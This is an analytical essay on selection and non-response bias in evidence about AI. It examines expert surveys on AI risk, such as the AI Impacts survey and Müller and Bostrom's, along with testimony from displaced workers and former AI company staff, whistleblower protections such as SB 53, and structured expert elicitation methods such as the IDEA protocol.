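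In the survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. People seem to judge their own industry more kindly. But the question was about how companies behave, and someone can distrust AI companies while expecting AI to do a lot of good. The survey's main findings don't break down overall optimism by employer, income or investments.

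Experts were less optimistic than the public on some questions. They were much more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers (62% against 33%) and slightly more likely to be highly concerned about AI giving people inaccurate information (70% against 66%).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a later survey that included a group with no obvious stake in AI. In April and May 2026, 57.5% of the AI experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years, compared with 42.0% of the public. Superforecasters were the most optimistic group, at 69.8%. They were chosen for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, whether or not they had any connection to AI, so the claim gives no reason to expect them to be more optimistic than AI experts.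 Some may own shares in AI companies, but the published results don't divide any group by financial stake.

Experts were almost equally optimistic in the two surveys, but the public was not, so the gap between them was 39 percentage points in the Pew survey and about 16 on the panel. Opinion may have changed in the twenty months between the surveys, and differences in how they sampled the public or worded their questions could also matter. Anyone who cites the gap as evidence of experts' self-interest should explain why it was more than twice as large in the Pew survey.

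The Senate's forum on doomsday scenarios in December 2023 provides more direct evidence about money. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, asked the 17 participants how likely advanced AI was to end in disaster. Russell told Miller that several people had answered zero and that they were "almost perfectly" the ones with a financial interest. This is one participant's account of a private meeting, and Russell was a prominent advocate of the opposite view. Even if his account is accurate, it doesn't show that money changed anyone's mind, since people who see no danger in AI are more willing to invest in it.

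### Optimism and belief in fast progress

In the 2026 panel, the groups that expected AI to advance faster were also more optimistic that it would do good. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. But expecting AI to advance quickly is different from expecting it to do good, and three group averages can't show whether the same individuals expected both.

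Experts combine predictions about AI's power with optimism or worry in different ways. Russell told the Senate that AI able to do everything people can would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, but he still wanted developers to pause. Narayanan and Kapoor are reassuring because they expect change to be slow. A survey that asks only how powerful AI will become therefore can't measure optimism, and counting everyone who predicts rapid progress as an optimist would misclassify some of the most worried experts.

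### Warnings from people who have done well

Some of the people who have gained most from AI have also given some of the strongest warnings about it. Dario Amodei, who runs a company that sells AI, has warned that it could cause heavy losses of entry-level office jobs. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, said in an open letter that institutions "must act now" on AI's economic effects, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). Some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed the letter.

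Few people have had more successful careers than Nobel laureates, so the letter is good evidence that success doesn't always make experts complacent. The four-sentence letter warns that AI could displace jobs on a large scale, but it also says AI could bring major gains in living standards. The number of signatures can't be used to estimate what share of economists are worried, because signatories select themselves and the count doesn't include economists who saw the letter and declined to sign.

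Warnings from company heads may also serve their interests. A warning that a product could replace half of all junior office workers advertises its capabilities, and strict rules can keep smaller competitors out. Participants at the doomsday forum discussed the suspicion that companies were seeking such rules, but attendees told Miller that the group quickly rejected it. A theory that attributes both reassurance and alarm to self-interest can't predict which one a chief executive will offer.

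Sam Altman's job alone can't explain why his position on AI regulation changed, since he was running OpenAI both before and after the change. In 2023 he openly supported regulation, but at a Senate hearing in May 2025 he and other industry leaders were much more resistant to it, as Tech Policy Press' *Sam Altman Testifies at US Senate Hearing on AI Competitiveness* describes.

Selection also affects how common alarm is among safety researchers, because people who worry about AI are more likely to choose safety work. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 AI researchers are very worried, and 20% of them go into safety research, compared with 2% of the others. Of the resulting 380 safety researchers, 200 (53%) would be very worried, although only 10% of all the researchers are. The safety researchers could still be right, since they may have studied the dangers more closely. But a poll of them, such as the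 February 2026 survey of safety leaders, can't show what AI researchers in general think.

The evidence so far gives little support to the claim that optimism about AI comes mostly from people who benefit. AI experts are more optimistic than the public and more likely to expect to gain, but superforecasters are more optimistic still, and many people with a great deal to gain have issued warnings. A better test would be to ask respondents about their employer, income and AI investments, and compare people who know the same amount about AI but have different amounts at stake. To test the claim about past winners, researchers would also have to ask whether respondents or their family members had lost a job to earlier technologies.

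### When a speaker's history matters

How a speaker came to be heard matters when listeners have to take a statement on trust. If an engineer says she has seen a company's unpublished safety tests and that the results are reassuring, nobody outside the company can check. Listeners then need to know why they are hearing from her and not from a colleague who saw the same tests.

The way organisers choose a speaker can remove nearly all the value of honest testimony. Suppose 90% of the experts who saw the tests would call a system safe if it were safe, and 30% would mistakenly do so if it were dangerous. If an organiser picks one expert at random and that expert says the system is safe, a listener who began with a 50% belief that it is safe should raise that to 75%. Now suppose the organiser asks ten experts, who judge independently, and gives the platform to one who says the system is safe.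 The organiser would almost certainly find such an expert if the system were safe, and would have a 97% chance of finding one if it were dangerous, so a listener who began at 50% should move only to about 51%.

An organiser who wants a frightening speaker can make a warning worthless in the same way. In both cases the remedy is to publish how many experts the organiser approached and what the others said.

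None of this affects an argument that listeners can check for themselves. Andreessen's list of past panics, for example, would be just as weak if a critic of the technology industry had written it. Rejecting a claim merely because of its source is known as the genetic fallacy.

The doomsday forum included both kinds of statement. A participant who put the risk at zero and gave no reasons was asking the senators to trust his judgement, so his investments were relevant. Russell argued that people are entitled to dismiss the risk if they know how to control such a system, and pointed out that nobody in the room had claimed to know. The senators could assess that argument without asking how he came to be invited, for instance by asking the sceptics whether the risk might be negligible for some other reason.

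Many statements mix argument and testimony. A reader may easily verify every fact in an argument but still have to trust the author's choice of facts. Knowing the author's history can help the reader decide where to look for missing facts, such as occupations that disappeared or predictions that failed, but it can't show that anything is missing. A specialist can assess a technical proof as an argument, but to a reader who can't follow it, the proof is little more than testimony. That reader can look for specialists with different backgrounds who have checked it.

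In the public comments on AI rules, businesses seem to rely more on trust than other organisations do. Tran and colleagues found that, in comments of similar length, civil society organisations cited every type of evidence two to three times as often as businesses. They conclude that business comments depend more on status and the organisation's own experience. Their data can't show what each citation was for, and a long list of references may be as selective as a list of old panics. Many citations are also to the commenter's own work, and 38 commenters, from several kinds of organisation, made 55% of these. Readers can check a claim based on such a source if it publishes its data and methods, but otherwise they still have to trust the commenter.

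## Choosing whom to survey and getting doubters to answer

The people running a survey can invite everyone on a list, rather than only those a journalist or committee chair decides to call. Selection still occurs when somebody chooses the list and when the people on it decide whether to respond, since most of them usually ignore the invitation.

The sampling frame is the list from which researchers draw a survey sample. If it leaves out part of the target population, the survey will miss those people even if everyone invited responds. Non-response bias is the error that occurs when the people who answer hold different views from those who were invited but didn't answer.

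### What each list leaves out

Anyone who wants expert opinion on AI could start from several lists:

| Sampling frame | What these people can speak to | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Recent authors at AI conferences | How AI systems work and what researchers expect next | Company staff who don't publish, and authors at other venues |
| Staff of AI companies | Unreleased systems and how companies test them | Former staff, and people who chose not to work there |
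| Economists | Effects on jobs, wages and growth | Most people with technical knowledge of AI, and the workers themselves |
| Workers in exposed occupations | What AI has done to their own work and pay | Workers who already lost such jobs, and beginners whom nobody hired |

Whom to survey depends on the question. Conference authors know a lot about what AI systems can do, but few have studied how labour markets adjust.

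All four lists cover people who are in a field or job now, so they miss those who have left. A survey of the researchers who remain will overstate how much progress the field expects if the others left because they decided AI was overhyped, and will understate the alarm if they left because the work frightened them. An older list would include some of the people who left. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) built their list from people who had posted AI papers to an online repository at any time from January 2020 to February 2024. Of the 4,260 people whose answers they analysed, 32 said their job did not involve AI at all.

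People who never entered the field are harder to find because nobody keeps a list of those who considered a career in AI and chose something else. A researcher could start with everyone who took a computer science degree in a given year and compare those who went into AI with those who didn't.

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The best-documented case is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on the 2023 round. The researchers tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. They received 2,778 responses, or 15% of the working addresses. People who had recently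 changed jobs were probably more likely to have a dead address, so some of them may never have received the survey.

The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, and 38% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. But 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, so people can cite the survey for reassurance as well as for alarm.

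Researchers who fear AI may be keener to answer questions about it, so Grace and colleagues took several precautions. They wrote to each author individually and sent a private link, to keep the survey from spreading among like-minded colleagues. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. But it named some of the researchers running the survey, gave their affiliations and linked to earlier rounds, so a curious recipient could have worked out more.

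They also offered $50, or an equivalent gift to charity, for a survey that took about 16 minutes. Payment gives people who don't care about the subject a reason to answer. To see whether it worked, they first offered the money to 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so they extended the offer to everyone. They announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. Reminders seem to matter a lot. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, 8–9% of recipients responded to early invitations in 2022, compared with about 17% after several reminders.

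As another safeguard, a computer assigned each respondent a random subset of the questions. This kept the survey short and meant that the people who saw one question were, on average, like those who saw another. It also meant that fewer people answered each question than took the survey. An average of 96% of those who saw a normal question answered it, though critics have sometimes taken the smaller numbers as a sign that people skipped questions.

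Random assignment also let the researchers test their wording. They asked about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in three ways. The median answer was 5% for any cause, 5% for any cause within 100 years, and 10% for humans failing to control AI. A single cause can't be more likely than all causes together, so the answers are rough guesses that depend partly on wording.

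The 2023 round seems to be the latest with published results. In July 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) asked for newer surveys, and Katja Grace, who leads the project, replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. AI Impacts' FAQ, written later, still describes them as "coming soon".

### What the participation checks found

Grace and colleagues looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Women answered at about 66% of the base rate, people with undergraduate degrees from Asia at about 84%, and authors with at least 1,000 citations at about 69%. The largest gap was for people in industry, who were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.

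A gap like this distorts a result only if the group is large enough and its views are different enough. Women were about 10% of those invited and, because fewer of them responded, about 7% of those who answered. Even if women and men differed by 20 percentage points on some question, correcting for this gap would change the overall figure by less than one point. Respondents in industry and in universities gave the same median probability of extinction or a similar outcome, 5%. Those who had studied in Asia gave 10%, so the results would have been slightly more alarming if more of them had responded.

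Of all respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 48% of those who had worked in their field for 20 years or more. Survivorship could explain this gap if worried researchers were more likely to leave the field. But people who joined recently may have been more worried from the start, or long experience may make researchers calmer. The survey can't separate these explanations because it reached only researchers who were still publishing.

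AI Impacts relies most on a different check. It asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Fear of AI is unlikely to be why people who had thought about this "a little" or "very little" took the survey, yet their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome was also 5%. The median was 9% among those who had thought about it a lot.

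This is good evidence that committed worriers did not produce the 5% figure, but how far apart the two groups are is less clear. One table shows that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, while another puts the median for those who had "thought more" at 5%. These figures can't both be right unless the tables define the group differently. The check also can't show whether people who had thought hard about the risk and dismissed it declined to answer.

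### People who stopped partway

Some critics suspected that sceptics gave up when they reached the questions about extinction. AI Impacts responds by considering the worst case, in which the people who answered at least one question but did not reach the end, about 5%, were the least worried. Out of every 100 people who started, the true median would be around the 50th, counting up from the least worried. Without the five least worried, that person would be the 45th of the remaining 95, or at about the 47th percentile of the recorded answers.

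AI Impacts then supposes that the least worried 5% of those who reached the final extinction question also skipped it. That moves the true median to about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers. The answer there is 5%, the same as at the recorded median, so dropouts can't have created the result.

The calculation covers only people who answered at least one question. Another 492 opened the survey and left without answering any. They could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction, so AI Impacts doubts that many left because of that mention. Many were probably just busy, so it is very unlikely that all 492 would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance. If they had, the share giving 5% or more would have fallen from 58% to about 49%, and the median would have been just below 5%.

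About 15,000 people with working addresses never opened the survey. So many answers are missing that the median could be almost anything under the same kind of worst-case assumption.

### What a 15% response leaves open

In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a long forum discussion of the results, one critic argued that checks of this kind can't make up for 85% of people ignoring the survey. The critic noted that some leading medical journals expect response rates above 60%, and suspected that researchers who weren't concerned about AI hadn't opened the email. Two groups can match on sex, employer and citations and still disagree about the risk from AI.

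AI Impacts replies that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. This is a fair defence of the researchers' effort, but if most large surveys have rates this low, they may all be biased.

A defender in the discussion asked how large the bias would have to be. Suppose 40% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and call them the concerned group. The true share depends on how much more likely concerned researchers were to answer:

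| How much more likely concerned researchers were to answer | True share who are concerned |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 40% |
| 1.5 times | 31% |
| 2 times | 25% |
| 3 times | 18% |
| 6 times | 10% |

The defender thought that even a ratio of 2 was implausible, because the invitation was vague and the largest gaps between demographic groups were around 1.5. No one has measured the ratio, but this judgement seems reasonable. The exact figure of 40% is sensitive to the ratio, but someone who reassures the public that almost no AI researchers take the danger seriously would have to explain why concerned researchers were more than six times as likely to answer as unconcerned ones.

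The critic suggested writing to 4,000 randomly chosen researchers and offering each $100. If 30% replied, that would produce 1,200 answers for $120,000, less than the roughly $139,000 that the $50 payments would have cost if everyone had taken them. The random error would still be no more than about three percentage points. Grace replied that she had offered $100 the year before and that, if anything, it had lowered the response rate. The principle of trying harder to get answers from a smaller sample is still sound, because that might reduce bias, while doubling the number of answers would not. AI Impacts lists paying some people much more than $50 as a way to estimate the bias that remains.

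Paying people is unlikely to persuade those who object to the questions to answer them. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He objected that many were written from the viewpoint of people who fear extinction, and that some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. Another researcher, Tim van Erven, took part and regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

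Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, did not answer the survey because she generally ignores requests for work from strangers. She also criticised the sampling frame for leaving out the main conferences on AI and ethics. If researchers at those conferences worry more about discrimination than about extinction, the survey would miss their view even if everyone sampled from the six venues responded.

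In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined its survey a link where they could explain why. Only 12 did, out of tens of thousands. Two said they wanted to prevent the harm they expected from such research, for example by drawing attention away from systemic problems and towards long-term risks. Twelve people are far too few to show how common this reason is, especially since they too had chosen to reply.

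### Pressing people who refused

An earlier survey shows how much can depend on the list. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013, and asked each person how likely advanced AI was to end in existential catastrophe:

| Group | Invited | Response rate | Average chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 49% | 18% |
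| Participants in conferences on human-level AI | 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29% | 8% |

The two groups that gave the highest figures had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. They were also the most likely to answer, supplying two thirds of the responses although they were only about a third of the people invited. The average across all respondents was 18%, but weighting each group by the number of people invited would have lowered it to about 12%.

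The invitation asked people to respond "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". That didn't persuade Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI research since the 1960s and had given a keynote at the philosophy conference. He replied: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He thought anyone who talked of imminent superintelligence didn't understand how AI research had failed.

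Müller and Bostrom feared that others who thought like Dreyfus had not answered their survey. They picked 28 non-respondents at random from two of the groups, pressed them by personal email, and got three more answers. The two from highly cited authors predicted human-level AI earlier than was typical for their group, and the third was mixed. Müller and Bostrom cautiously concluded that they had found no sign that non-respondents expected it later than respondents did.

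Pressing a random sample of refusers is the right way to seek the missing opinions. But 25 of the 28 still didn't answer, so the test had the same nonresponse problem as the survey. The three who answered were probably the least opposed, and were unlikely to include anyone who felt as strongly as Dreyfus. Müller and Bostrom also reported the comparison only for dates, not for the chance of catastrophe.

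Some doubters did answer Müller and Bostrom's survey. When asked by what year human-level AI would be 90% likely, 28 of the 170 respondents ticked "never". Müller and Bostrom excluded these answers from their averages, so their median of 2075 describes only the people who named a year. Grace and colleagues handled "never" answers better by recording them as 100 million years, which kept the people who gave them in the median.

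### Two surveys that asked about concerns

O'Donovan and colleagues also criticise the Expert Survey, mainly for asking researchers to forecast. They argue that asking for probabilities hides the uncertainty and variety of opinion in the field. In the summer of 2024 they asked an open question instead: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Someone who objects to estimating the probability of extinction can still answer that question.

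About 3% named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the attention such risks receive. It is useful evidence about researchers' priorities, but it doesn't contradict the 5% median, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry more about criminals using today's systems. The 3% figure also depends on the coding, which put alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and disempowerment in separate categories. Together with existential risk, these account for up to 12% of answers.

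AI Impacts gives the response rate of this survey as 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. Both figures are based on the same 99,516 invitations. The higher rate matches the 7,595 people who started the survey, and the lower one matches the 4,260 whose answers the researchers analysed because they had finished it and ticked a consent box. In total, 5,318 people finished the survey, or about 5% of those invited. The closest comparable figure for the Expert Survey in 2023 is 14%.

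O'Donovan and colleagues paid nobody and sent two reminders, which may explain much of the difference. They assume some self-selection but don't report comparing respondents with non-respondents. Seventy-seven percent of their respondents came from universities or research organisations. People working in firms were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI, so a fuller response from industry might have made the results somewhat more reassuring.

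*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) used a much smaller and more mixed list. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at one large AI conference, but also about 100 doctoral students, some 20 of his own LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from a fellowship he belonged to. About 10% (111 people) responded, and 77% of them agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

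Safety researchers made up only about 9% of the respondents, so even if all of them agreed, removing them would lower the figure only to about 75%. The 90% of invitees who didn't respond matter much more. Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. He also asked participants to read a passage partway through, in most cases a warning about AI or other technology, and only 87 of the 111 reached the last third of the survey. His results on whether reading changed people's minds therefore leave out anyone who gave up at that point.

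Field also found that the participants who knew least about AI safety concepts were the least concerned, and suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. Non-response alone could produce that pattern. Suppose half of all researchers are concerned, whether or not they know the concepts, but well-informed sceptics answer half as often as everyone else because they have seen such surveys before and dislike them. Then 67% of the well-informed respondents will be concerned, compared with 50% of the others. Non-response can therefore distort the relationship between two answers as well as the averages. Even without this bias, the pattern may arise because worry leads people to study the subject.

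### Signs of trouble in a published survey

Many problems show up in the invitation letter and the questionnaire. Müller and Bostrom published both, as did Grace and colleagues, so it is a bad sign if a survey's authors publish neither. A reader can also look for these signs, whether the result is reassuring or alarming:

- The authors stress how many people answered but say little about how many they invited. The teams behind the two largest surveys here each called theirs the largest of its kind, which has no bearing on bias.
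- The response rate is hard to find, or the authors don't say whether it counts people who started, finished or entered the analysis.
- The invitation reveals what the organisers think. Müller and Bostrom's letter said that the results would appear in a book called *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*.
- A sceptic can't answer without accepting a premise, or the analysts discard answers such as "never" and "don't know".
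- The authors compare respondents with non-respondents only on traits such as sex and seniority, then conclude that the two groups think alike.
- Results for a subgroup come from a handful of people. Fewer than a dozen safety researchers answered Field's survey.
- The headline covers more than the survey did. News reports in January 2024 said that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment, and the researchers were recent authors at six venues.

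## Taking evidence from people who lost, left or cannot speak freely

A survey of thousands can lose a few replies without changing much, but a hearing, a set of interviews or an expert group may depend on ten people. Choosing the ten at random is not enough. If a fifth of the people affected by a technology lost out, ten random picks would include none of them about 11% of the time. Organisers of small groups therefore have to look for missing people deliberately. Suppose they want to know what happened to the staff of a call centre that brought in AI:

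1. Before choosing any witnesses, they write down everyone whom the change could have affected. The list includes agency workers, and school-leavers who would have applied for jobs that the centre no longer offers.
2. They compare the list with the people who have agreed to speak. An old payroll will name staff who have since left.
3. They seek evidence from the absent people, or a substitute such as an anonymous statement, a wage record or an account from someone who knew them.
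4. They record what is still missing. If 250 people left the centre, and the organisers traced 140 and interviewed 60, readers should learn that 190 gave no evidence.

The organisers looked for people who had lost out, so the share of losers among their witnesses can't be used to estimate the share among everyone affected. The interviews can show how people lost out and which losses are missing from the official figures. Finding out how many people lost out requires a survey or records.

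### People who lost work

The Displaced Worker Survey is the main regular source of testimony from Americans who lost their jobs. The government has added it to its monthly household survey every second January since 1984. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Technical Note*, interviewers ask about job losses over the last three calendar years for everyone aged 20 or over. Displaced workers then answer questions about their old and new pay, how long they went without work and whether they moved to find work.

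The survey leaves out the self-employed, so a freelance illustrator who loses all her clients to AI does not count as displaced. Including people who had held their job for less than three years raises the number of displaced workers for 2023 to 2025 from 3.3 million to 7.4 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That difference matters if AI mainly affects newer staff. One member of a household may answer for another, so some answers are second-hand. IPUMS's *Displaced Worker Supplement Sample Notes* also warn against simple comparisons over time. Before 1994 the survey asked about the previous five years, so the count would have fallen when the period was shortened even if nothing else had changed.

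Asking about three years at once also relies on memory, and what people remember may depend on how things turned out. Someone who found a better job within a month may no longer think of herself as having lost one. *Reconsidering the Consequences of Worker Displacements* (Flaaen, Shapiro and Sorkin, 2017) linked a different survey, which asks about the previous four months, to employers' wage records. Of the workers who left a firm while it was shedding at least 30% of its staff, 55% gave a reason that pointed to the firm's troubles. When earlier researchers linked the Displaced Worker Survey to Californian records, at most 14% of such workers reported being displaced. Flaaen and colleagues think faulty recall explains the difference.

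The earlier study, *Estimating the "True" Cost of Job Loss*, by von Wachter, Handwerker and Hildreth, found that losses were significantly larger than the survey alone suggested, once errors in reported pay were corrected. The researchers thought that even the corrected figures might be too low. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people who recovered quickly were the most likely to forget losing a job, because the survey would then exaggerate the average loss. A plausible explanation of who is missing therefore still needs to be checked.

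Wage records, such as those from Pennsylvania, don't depend on memory, but they don't show why anyone left. Researchers usually identify job losses in them by counting departures from fast-shrinking firms. In the data that Flaaen and colleagues used, this rule missed over 70% of the job losses that workers blamed on their employer's troubles. It would also miss losses at an employer that used AI to cut one post at a time. The rule also counted people who had left by choice. About one in six of those who left during a mass layoff had quit to take another job, and their pay rose compared with similar workers who stayed.

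Records are weakest for the people who may have lost most. Of those who left during a mass layoff, 42% had no recorded pay for at least one calendar year in the next four. Studies usually drop such people, as the Pennsylvania pay study did, because the records don't show whether someone is looking for work or has retired. Flaaen and colleagues could tell them apart using the survey answers, and adding back only those who were looking for work roughly doubled the estimated long-term loss of earnings.

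Oral histories, long recorded interviews about a person's life, can cover matters that neither source does, such as why someone turned down retraining. But they include only people who lived long enough to take part, stayed easy to find and agreed to talk. Those people may also remember a layoff differently after a good or bad decade. Interviewers will get a more representative sample by trying to reach everyone on an old payroll than by advertising for volunteers, and they can check dates and wages against the records.

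### People who left AI companies

Former staff of AI companies may know things that no outsider does, such as how managers reacted to a failed safety test. In May 2024 Vox revealed the terms OpenAI had set for departing employees. According to the passage Willison (2024) quotes, the exit agreement barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

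Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. But a threat can keep people quiet even if nobody carries it out. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that within a week the company was releasing most former employees from the non-disparagement terms and had promised not to cancel their equity.

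In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, set up anonymous reporting channels, support open criticism and not retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed. The signatures themselves suggest that current employees felt less free to speak than former ones. Six of the eight former employees gave their names, but only one of the five current employees did. He worked at Google DeepMind, and the four at OpenAI signed anonymously.

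The letter's signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. California has since passed SB 53, which covers the most powerful AI models and took effect on 1 January 2026 (METR, 2026). The law forbids developers to make or enforce contracts that stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers to the authorities. Counsel Stack reproduces the text, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains who qualifies. Koivula and Koch summarise the EU's Whistleblowing Directive, which has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

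The United States still had no federal whistleblower law for AI employees in August 2026, when Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) called on Congress to pass one in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Senator Chuck Grassley had introduced a bill in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

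| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, on dangers | Employees responsible for managing the risk of serious safety incidents | Danger from certain AI risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and some managers and colleagues |
| California's general law | All employees | Suspected breaches of any law, including SB 53 | Government agencies, public bodies holding a hearing or inquiry, and some managers and colleagues |
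| EU directive | Employees, former workers, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The organisation, national authorities and, in some situations, the public |
| Grassley's bill (not law in August 2026) | AI employees | Breaches of law, or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, safety or national security | The organisation and outside authorities |

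SB 53 also bars the largest developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an employee who believes her company has falsely reassured the public can report it to the authorities. But according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators narrowed the bill. They exempted reasonable statements made in good faith and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The Institute for Law & AI points out that AI companies often use contractors to test their systems' safety. It also doubts that a fine of up to $10,000 for retaliation would deter a company with revenue above $500 million, although an employee can also sue for damages.

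These laws mainly protect reports to authorities or within a company. They offer little protection to someone who tells a researcher, a journalist or a private expert panel that she thinks a system is dangerous, except where EU law allows public disclosure. An organiser can't promise her protection and shouldn't press her to break an agreement.

Even where the law applies, retaliation can be hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, according to Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protections. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denies the discrimination. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but her former colleagues may become more cautious either way.

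The people who do speak may not be typical of those who left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, had risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign the exit agreement. His refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere, but few people would make the same choice, and those who would are probably more worried than most.

Suppose 200 people have left a company, and 50 of them are alarmed about its technology. If all of them were free to speak, 12 of the alarmed and 6 of the others would do so publicly, so two thirds of the speakers would be alarmed, compared with a quarter of everyone who left. If an exit agreement silences half of the alarmed speakers, half of the remaining speakers are alarmed, which is still twice the share among everyone who left. Evidence that a company silences critics therefore doesn't show that the public record is too optimistic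 overall. To find out what former employees think, a researcher would have to approach all 200.

This matters much less when someone who left describes a particular event, such as a safety test that managers skipped, because documents or a second witness can confirm the account.

A researcher could also measure the effect of OpenAI's restrictions by listing everyone who left before May 2024 and comparing what they said publicly in the year before OpenAI lifted the restrictions with what they said in the year after. More criticism afterwards would suggest that the restrictions had kept people quiet, although the publicity could have prompted some of it.

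Reassurance from current employees needs the same scrutiny. If someone could lose their job for calling a system unsafe, their statement that it is safe is weak evidence. Organisers should ask every witness which agreements limit what they can say, and record "cannot answer" separately from "no concerns". An intermediary whom both sides trust can verify an anonymous witness's employment without revealing their name.

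### Rules for a small expert group

Including the missing people in a discussion doesn't ensure that they will influence the result. A displaced worker may defer to a professor, and a junior researcher to the head of a laboratory. Structured elicitation, a set of rules for collecting judgements, reduces the pressure to defer.

The IDEA protocol is a well-documented method for collecting a group's judgements, named after its steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Members first study a question alone and give a private estimate. For a quantity, they state the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies in that range. A facilitator then shows the group everyone's answers, and members discuss the evidence and resolve any differences in how they understood the question. Each member then gives a second private estimate, and the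 organisers average these. The Sheffield protocol also starts with private judgements, but the group then agrees on what an impartial observer of the discussion would reasonably believe. This produces a considered joint view, but it can hide dissent.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the method with questions about the Great Barrier Reef. They emailed 305 people and randomly divided the 76 who took part into eight groups. Participants estimated 14 quantities that scientists would soon measure, such as the number of stranded turtles. The groups' average estimates were almost always more accurate than those of individual members, and the second round improved both individual and group estimates.

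The groups did better partly because of arithmetic. The error of an average cannot exceed the members' average error, and it is smaller whenever some members guess too high and others too low. The improvement in the second round is better evidence for the protocol, because arithmetic doesn't guarantee it. But Hemming and colleagues only compared groups with individuals and second estimates with first ones. They did not compare the protocol with an ordinary meeting. Their questions also had answers within months, while many questions about AI will take decades to settle.

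Averaging can't correct an error that everyone in the group shares. Suppose 30% of the workers dismissed from an industry found comparable jobs, and five experts who know only people still in the industry guess 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60%. Their average is 50%, which is 20 points too high, the same as their average individual error. If two dismissed workers join the group and guess 10% and 20%, the average falls to 40%. It could fall further in a second round of guesses if the two workers tell the experts something the experts didn't know.

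Choosing panel members by reputation can defeat the purpose of the panel. Hemming and colleagues cite research showing that in many fields, experience, education and colleagues' recommendations don't predict how well people judge uncertain quantities. Hemming's team asked each participant to nominate three experts and three people who wouldn't normally count as experts but might have some insight. The organisers of an AI panel could also ask each member to nominate someone who has left the field and someone who disagrees with them.

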